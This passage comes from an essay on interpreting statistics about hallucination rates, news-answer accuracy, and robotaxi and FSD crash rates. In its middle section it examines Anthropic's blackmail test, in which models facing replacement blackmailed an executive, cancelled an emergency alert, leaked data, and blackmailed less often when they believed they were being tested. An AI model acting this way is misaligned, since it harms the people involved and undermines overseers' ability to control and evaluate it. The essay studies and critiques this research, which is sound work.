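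An average o3 response contained 7.7 correct claims and therefore roughly one wrong one, yet 78% of responses had no major error. Most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses. Both measures also depend on how a model writes. Adding safe, obvious claims can lower the percentage of claims that are wrong, and writing less can lower the percentage of responses with a major error.

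The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used a much broader definition of failure. Journalists from public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. EBU (2025) reported that 45% had at least one "significant issue". The journalists marked the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, so an answer could fail even if every sentence in it was true. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%.

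The choice of threshold mattered as much as the definition. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that 81% of answers had a problem, counting minor ones. A reporter could have led with 81%, 45% or 20% for the same answers. The headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* used the 45% figure, though "error" better describes the 20% figure. DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the study, wrote that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", though an answer with a missing source does not necessarily misrepresent anything.

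The average also doesn't show how much the products differed. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. According to a copy of the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three had an average failure rate of about 35%. The assistants had also been improving, as the failure rate in the BBC's own results fell from 51% in February 2025 to 37% in the later study.

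A more recent study has an even wider gap between its headline figure and its rate of factual errors. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. The questions, the criteria and two of the four products were different from those in the broadcasters' study, so the difference between its 45% and this 90% does not show that chatbots have become twice as bad.

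Some factual errors are not hallucinations. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant mariners. The expected answer was 7%, from a BBC Hindi article. One model found an industry website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. The auditors counted this as an error, but the model had not made the number up.

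| Figure | What counts as a failure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 22% to 94% (AA-Omniscience) | A wrong answer | Hard questions the model did not get right |
| 12.7% (OpenAI, o3) | A wrong claim | Claims in ChatGPT responses |
| 22.0% (OpenAI, o3) | At least one major wrong claim | ChatGPT responses |
| 45% (EBU and BBC) | A significant issue of any type | Answers about the news |

Ranking these figures would be a mistake because they count errors differently. If a chatbot answered a question about an election with ten claims, got one minor date wrong and cited no sources, OpenAI would count one wrong claim in ten and no major error. The broadcasters would probably count the whole answer as a failure. Artificial Analysis would not count it at all, because it only uses questions whose answer is a single short fact.

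### Chances of rain

When a percentage comes without a reference class, people often supply their own, as the psychiatrist's patients did with Prozac. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days that follow weather like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this interpretation, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. A few people thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

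The Dutch media had carried rain probabilities since 1975, but across the whole sample, people who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives did only slightly better. Gigerenzer and colleagues put much of the blame on forecasters. The Dutch weather institute's website explained the percentages partly as the meteorologist's certainty and partly as how much of the country would get wet.

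However, the misreadings made little practical difference. Whichever interpretation people chose, their average threshold for taking an umbrella was between a 51% and 56% chance of rain. Misreading a hallucination rate could do more harm, because it can lead a buyer to choose the less accurate model.

### Conditional percentages

When Model A lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 90% of the time. Of all the answers it gives, 18% are wrong. Readers who think that nine in ten of its answers are wrong have confused a conditional probability with its reverse.

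The physicians made the same error when they mistook the mammogram's detection rate for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) summarises a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, in which 4% of participants solved such problems when given percentages and only 24% did when given natural frequencies. Many of Weber and colleagues' own participants converted the natural frequencies back into percentages, perhaps because they had learned to do probability that way at school.

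In the same meta-analysis, adding a visual aid raised success from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies and from 4% to 26% with percentages (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*).

Teaching can have a larger effect. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from percentages what a positive mammogram meant, and 87% could after learning to translate the percentages into natural frequencies. The skill fades, but not completely. Fenwick and colleagues cite a one-hour class for medical students, almost none of whom could solve the problems beforehand. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to use natural frequencies could solve them, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. In another experiment they describe, people who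 had learned the formula kept most of their skill for five weeks if they were offered a reward, so teaching the formula can also work. These people all had training, and some had a reward, but newspaper readers get neither.

Natural frequencies also don't help with every kind of question. The percentage of all questions that a model gets wrong is a joint probability because it combines two events (the model lacks the right answer *and* gives a wrong one). Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, tested 335 German students on joint probability problems and found no general advantage for natural frequencies. When the numbers were in a two-by-two table, students did better with percentages.

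It is therefore probably safest for writers to convert hallucination rates into counts themselves. Readers who see only a hallucination rate of 90% have to guess the denominator, and even if they guess correctly, they cannot work out how many answers were wrong. Writers can give them that number by reporting the full counts: "Out of 1,000 hard questions, Model A answered 800 correctly and 180 wrongly, and declined to answer 20."

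## Anthropic's blackmail test

The best-known figure on AI blackmail comes from a single fictional scenario, whereas hallucination rates usually come from hundreds or thousands of different questions. Researchers at Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model, and Claude Opus 4, then the company's flagship model, attempted blackmail in 96 of its runs.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes the test. The model plays "Alex", an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. Its instructions are to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global outlook, that a new AI with opposite goals will replace it later that day, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible for the replacement, is having an affair.

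The researchers also tried to rule out other ways of preventing the switch. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, and it could always let the replacement go ahead.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies and also ran versions of the test with one or both pressures removed. The table shows how often seven of the models attempted blackmail.

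| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With both pressures present, 12 of the 16 models attempted blackmail in more than half of their runs. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use, with its own models or anyone else's. The Loss of Control Observatory's later data include an agent that publicly shamed a software maintainer, but it did so in retaliation, not as blackmail.

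### What the 96% measures

If chance is the only source of error, 96 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 90% to 98%. This confidence interval applies only to Claude Opus 4 reading that exact text, and changing the text moved the rate outside it. The rate fell to 37% when the researchers added an instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage. It was 86% without the conflicting goal and zero without either pressure.

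More runs would narrow the interval but would not show how AI agents generally behave when threatened with replacement. Researchers would need to sample many different situations to learn that, and the uncertainty would depend mostly on how many they sampled.

The rate also doesn't measure how often such situations arise. Suppose companies used a million email agents. If 1 in 100,000 of them were in Alex's position each year, a 96% rate would mean about 10 blackmail attempts a year. If 1 in 1,000 were, it would mean 960. Apart from the 96% rate, these numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones. Crash tests have the same limitation, because they measure what happens to a car in a crash without measuring how often drivers crash.

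The scenario was also not typical of its kind, because the researchers kept rewriting it to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Aengus Lynch, one of the study's authors, described "iterating hundreds of prompts" in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. The tuning makes the ranking of models unreliable, because a scenario tuned on another company's model might have made that model look worst. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B blackmailed in only 9% of runs in the main test. In a test of whether models would leak military blueprints when they had a conflicting goal but faced no threat of replacement, Qwen did so in 76% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 57%.

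Anthropic used a more extreme scenario to test whether models had any "red lines". Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived", but nine of the ten models in the results cancelled the alert at least once. One clear run is enough to show that a behaviour *can* occur, so it hardly matters for Anthropic's question whether a model cancelled the alert in 7% of runs or 94%.

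Rates are more useful for comparing versions of a test. The drop from 96% to 37% shows that a plain instruction helps but is not enough. The zeros in the last column of the table show that the pressures caused the blackmail.

### Real or a test?

A model might behave differently if it suspects a test. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and asked it to consider which before acting. In 500 runs, this happened:

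| What the model stated | Runs | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| It was in an evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
| The situation was real | 107 | 55.1% |
| Neither | 69 | Not given |

Anthropic concluded that its tests may underestimate how often models would misbehave in real situations. That is possible, but the researchers did not randomly assign whether the model believed the scenario was real. Something else about a run, such as how closely the model read the emails, could have affected both that belief and the model's behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model's written reasoning may be unreliable evidence.

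The notice added only one paragraph to the instructions, but it seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. Even if the model attempted blackmail in all 69 runs where it gave no verdict, the overall rate was at most 30%, far below the rates in the table of models.

### How the conditions got lost

Anthropic stated the test's conditions clearly in its announcement. In the opening highlights, it called the companies "hypothetical" and said that models misbehaved when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Further down, it wrote that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". But the first chart shows only five of the 16 models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. The four models with rates of 15% or less appear only in a later chart.

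Some readers seem to have mistaken the five models for all those tested. Nolan's (2025) Fortune story, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quoted Anthropic's caveats at length but reported that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. Seven models had lower rates, and 79% was the median. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a forum post defending the study, put "all models" above 80%.

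Other errors came from the outlets themselves. *Anthropic finds* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that "96% of top AI models" chose blackmail, which confuses the share of one model's runs with the share of the 16 models tested. The headline of *When AI Goes Rogue* (Harvey, 2025) claimed that "All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be". Llama 4 Maverick never did so in the main test, though it did in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt. iAfrica reversed a condition of the test by reporting that the models chose blackmail "despite having potential alternatives".

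Anthropic had first reported the behaviour a month earlier, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, reads like the report of a real event, and only the text underneath mentions a fictional test. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), is more accurate because a single scenario can demonstrate an ability.

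Research on health news suggests that exaggeration often starts with the institution that did the study. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Between 33% and 40% of the releases went further than the paper, depending on the type of claim. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer releases. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated.

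| Type of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The pattern held for two of the three types but not for advice, perhaps because journalists often have good reason to add it, such as a reminder not to eat too much chocolate.

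These comparisons cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, so the same research group ran a trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine press offices submitted 312 releases before publication. The researchers suggested more accurate wording, a caveat about cause and effect, or both for a random selection of the releases, then examined 2,257 news stories. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had set out to improve the wording and in 52% when they had not. Caveats appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had set out to add one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

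The trial was a weak test because press offices could reject the suggestions and many had already begun to write more cautiously. Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final text. When a release included a caveat, 20% of the resulting stories did too, compared with under 1% when it didn't. This comparison was not randomised, but journalists read press releases, so the caveats in the releases probably caused much of the difference.

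The trial did not show that caveats put journalists off, as press officers may fear. News outlets covered 53% of releases in the groups assigned a caveat and 56% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2014 study did not find significantly more coverage for exaggerated releases either. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news (confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04), so accurate releases may sometimes get less coverage.

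Four in five health news stories left out a caveat even when the press release had one. If AI news works the same way, Anthropic was right to include its caveats but could not expect most stories to repeat them. Reporters are probably more likely to keep a condition that is part of the claim. Anthropic put "simulated" in its chart titles ("Simulated Blackmail Rates"), but none of the June headlines quoted here kept the word.

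### Is a contrived test worth running?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI "scheming", including the blackmail test. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the blackmail test shows models can produce harmful behaviour. But they argue that it reveals little about how inclined models are to do so, or how common this would be in the real world, because nobody knows whether the models would have done the same in a less contrived scenario.

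They also suggest that a model in such a test may only be following instructions or playing a part, as an actor can play a gangster without being one. Anthropic's results give some support to the idea that models were following instructions. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether when it had no conflicting goal. But Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs without that goal, and in 37% when it had the goal but was told not to blackmail.

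The acting explanation is harder to rule out. Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later came to a similar view in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to how AIs behave in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation may be less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent playing a villain could still send a real threat from a real email account.

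Anthropic defends the test as a way to find failures in artificial situations and fix them before they happen in real ones. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* adds that such tests show which situations lead to which behaviours, so the situations need not be typical. Summerfield and colleagues reply that even people worried about the worst case must find out whether a behaviour is repeatable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out, for example, may be cheating or mistaken. The blackmail test checks repeatability better than most of the work they criticise, because Anthropic ran it 100 times on each model and included a control condition, but it does not establish how far the behaviour extends to other situations.

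The forum post also proposes measuring how long it takes people to elicit a bad behaviour. This would be useful because a 96% rate that appeared on the third prompt would be more worrying than one that appeared only after 300 attempts.

The best evidence for the defence is that Anthropic could use the result to find and fix a gap in Claude 4's safety training without knowing how common blackmail would be. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail largely to this gap. The training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools such as email.

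The test had another purpose besides finding failures. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that it was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That aim is closer to persuading than informing, which doesn't make the results wrong but does give readers a reason to check how the researchers chose the scenario.

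The argument reached policymakers in a cruder form. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, complained that the researchers had to revise the prompt "over 200 times". This fits Lynch's account, but Sacks did not mention that prompts tuned on two Claude models also worked on most of the others. On the same programme, Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, overstated the result instead. She said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but in the blackmail test the researchers had given the models access to the emails.

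### From 96% to zero

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved "a perfect score" on its test, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail, whereas earlier models had blackmailed "up to 96% of the time". The report, *Teaching Claude why*, is a shorter version of the post by Kutasov and colleagues.

The experiments behind this show how a test score can improve much more than the model does. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

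Yet training on cases resembling the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

A different kind of training did carry over. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations lowered the rate on the three tests about as much as the earlier training had, with a small fraction of the text, and the resulting model also did better in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the final rate was zero, but a later comparison in the same post (a 19-fold reduction from 19%) implies about 1%.

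A perfect score can therefore mean different things for different models. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A score of zero is better evidence of safety for Opus 4.5 and its successors, though Kutasov and colleagues caution that it is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

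The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) explained that the 96% blackmail rate was "not a real-world prevalence rate", but also reported that Anthropic had "eliminated the behaviour from production models". The zero rate behind the second claim comes from the same kind of constructed test as the 96%, so it cannot be a real-world rate either.

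Even within the test, a score of zero is an estimate of the model's blackmail rate. A model with a true rate of 1% would have more than a one-in-three chance of making no attempt in 100 runs. The score also depends on what counts as blackmail. In one run of the original study, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat to Johnson but emailed his wife about the affair, pretending to be an automated security system. Anthropic described this as harmful, but not as blackmail.

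Newer models may also recognise the scenario as a test, because Anthropic published the code in June 2025 and the story of Kyle Johnson's affair has spread widely online since. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it stated that it was in a test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their training experiments by using models that had finished their initial training on internet text before the study came out. For models trained since then, some of the improvement could come from recognising the test.

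## Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Unlike Anthropic's blackmail test, crash statistics for self-driving cars can show how often failures happen in everyday use, because miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes both its crashes and its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

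Waymo also publishes the rates, which are 0.01 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Readers told only "95% fewer" would have to guess them, as readers of the BBC's mushroom story did. If 10,000 people each drove 10,000 miles a year, they would drive 100 million miles in total. The table shows how many such crashes they would be in each year at each rate.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Waymo's rate is lower by |
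|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 1 | 21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 67 | 377 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 29 | 161 | 82% |

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on very few Waymo crashes. Waymo's figures imply 3, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, even if chance is the only source of error. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and it marks a case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. The 82% reduction for all injuries is more reliable because it is based on about 183 Waymo crashes.

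### Building the benchmark

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo's newer data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected.

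The benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. It also gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

Waymo also raises the human rate for "any injury" crashes to account for those that people don't report. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment has a larger effect on the number of crashes avoided. In a September post, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes, but the unadjusted figure would be about 510. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so any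 underreporting of those crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. If it compared its own crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate, its cars would appear to crash almost twice as often as human drivers even if the two were equally safe.

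Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, including those in which someone hit its stationary car, and the human benchmark does the same. A self-driving car that brakes oddly could cause crashes for which the law would blame the driver behind, and removing those from Waymo's count alone would bias the comparison.

### The insurers' version

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

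The comparison included 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, counting doubtful cases. Over about 50 million miles, this gave Waymo a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

With all 372 included, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. That comparison would be unfair because Waymo reports even the lightest contact. In its latest data, 41% of collisions between vehicles or with objects changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

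Teoh and colleagues judged subjectively which crashes were too minor to report, but they would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 crashes for Waymo's crash rate to match that of human drivers. Across all companies, police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor. If that share also applied to Waymo, adding those crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

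The two studies disagree most about San Francisco:

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues' figures | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

The human rates differ by a factor of five, and the adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better for judging its effect on those streets, but outsiders should check how sensitive the result is to the weighting. Even with the least favourable pairing, Waymo's 0.67 against the researchers' 1.27, Waymo's rate would be 47% lower.

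The comparison by Teoh and colleagues may also have been too generous to Waymo because none of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 mph, while a fifth of the human drivers' crashes did, even with freeways excluded. Crashes on faster roads tend to cause worse injuries. The study is also not fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage and quotes IIHS's research chief on its website under the heading "Safety Research Partners".

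Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) focused on the one city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers', by 3%. But Waymo had only two crashes there, and one fewer would have made its rate about 48% lower than theirs. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that the Austin sample was small. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

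Other details changed as the findings spread. Smart Cities Dive gave the human rate as "4.06 crashes per VMT" (vehicle miles traveled), which would mean about four crashes every mile. It also reported that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often, without mentioning that the figure was based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

In June, Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers "in the same areas over the same period". Quartz (2026) reported this as "identical routes during the same timeframe", but Waymo weights its comparison by area, not by route. Waymo also takes its human data from papers published in 2024 and 2025, so its claim about the period cannot be quite right for miles driven in 2026.

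### What crashes per mile leave out

About half of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' study had nobody inside. A crash involving an empty car can injure fewer people, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better, but this explains only a small part of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, Waymo would have had about 29 crashes with injuries or unknown severity instead of 21. Human drivers would have had about 85. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and those crashes were also 82% less frequent than with human drivers.

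Empty miles matter more if robotaxis add to traffic. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall, but that arithmetic is wrong. If a Waymo mile carries 18% of the risk of a human one, crashes increase when more than about 5.5 Waymo miles replace each human mile. However, a Waymo trip taken instead of a train replaces no driving, so it adds risk from the first mile.

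A car can also make a dangerous mistake without crashing. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses in Austin. In January 2026, one Waymo passed a bus whose stop arms were extended after a remote worker answered "No" to a prompt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Nobody was hit, so the incident doesn't affect Waymo's crash rate.

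### Tesla's choice of comparator

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers the car while a person watches and can take over. Its crash rate therefore reflects both the software and the driver. In November 2025, Tesla claimed that cars using FSD had about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman called Tesla's report "marketing puffery", partly because the US average includes much older cars.

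Tesla's own numbers show how much the comparator matters. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists these rates for people driving without FSD:

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 1.5 |
| Tesla driver without active safety features | 855,000 | 1.2 |
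| Tesla driver with active safety features | 2.2 million | 0.45 |

People driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, have about 70% fewer major collisions than the average American driver. That accounts for 3.3 of Tesla's factor of seven, in multiplicative terms, and leaves a factor of about 2.1 for FSD. This fits the narrower comparison in Tesla's *Article 39* documents, which report 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than with people driving Teslas that have the same features.

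The comparison with Tesla's own cars, which Tesla calls "the most direct and statistically valid", doesn't prove that FSD causes the whole difference, because drivers choose when to switch it on and may do so when the driving is easy. In a 2026 letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office questioned Tesla's later claim of "85% less crashes", which is close to the sevenfold figure.

Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin, where the choice of human benchmark made the company look worse. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. That is about four times the human rate if people have one minor collision every 229,000 miles, as Tesla estimates, but more than eight times if they have one crash every 500,000 miles, a federal estimate. The federal estimate is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, so the larger multiple probably comes from comparing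 crashed vehicles with crashes. Using 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles instead would give about five times. Even that multiple is right only if the robotaxi crashes were serious enough for a human driver to report and the mileage estimate is accurate.

### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Driving also has an obvious measure of exposure, miles driven, and decades of records on human drivers. Most AI failures have nothing comparable to any of these. But no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that publishes enough mileage data for studies like Teoh and colleagues'.

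Federal crash counts can mislead readers who compare them without mileage. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites more than 2,400 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and nearly 340 involving fully automated ones between July 2021 and November 2023. These figures do not include how far either group drove, so the roughly sevenfold difference does not mean that driver assistance is seven times as dangerous.

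There are also far more reports than serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records for fully automated systems and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve automated driving. This left 736 crashes, plus two incidents that lacked a usable description. Only 159 of the 736 were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police.

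As with the invented office assistant, Waymo's crash count and crash rate moved in opposite directions. Its driverless, police-reportable crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. NHTSA also raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so fewer reports after that date would not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

Companies' reports can reveal defects even without mileage data. They are also more complete than press coverage, as suggested by the poor match between the AI Incident Database and California's mandatory reports.

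### Why deaths take longer to compare

A company whose cars have been involved in no deaths has not necessarily shown that they are safer than human drivers. If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. No deaths in 100 million miles is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per 100 million miles. The US average in 2022 was about 1.34 per 100 million miles, so cars with twice that death rate could plausibly have driven 100 million miles without a death.

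Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its record includes a death. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes a crash in which another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo.

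That crash came after the June cut-off and in a city outside Waymo's comparison. But it shows how sensitive a death rate is to a single event, even one that someone else caused. One death instead of none raises the upper limit from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*. Over 271 million miles, the limit would rise from 1.1 to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, from below the US average to above it.

The US average is also the wrong benchmark for city streets. In the places Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This rate includes every vehicle in a fatal crash, while the US average is based on deaths.) At that rate, Waymo would have been expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, and its total of zero would happen by chance about one time in three.

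Injuries can be compared sooner than deaths because they are far more common. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 1,024 injury crashes, 58 of them serious, based on Waymo's benchmark, but only about 6 fatal crashes based on Teoh and colleagues' rate. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths, though 6 expected fatal crashes would be enough to detect a very large improvement.

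### How much safer is safe enough

People can resent risk comparisons. In a 1988 guide for managers of chemical plants, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic sorted 14 kinds of comparison into five groups by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The top group included comparisons with the same risk at another time or with an official standard. The second included comparisons between alternative ways to do the same job, which would cover robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets. The bottom group included comparisons between unrelated risks, such as a factory's emissions and smoking. People may suspect that a manager who makes such a comparison is telling them which risks they ought to accept.

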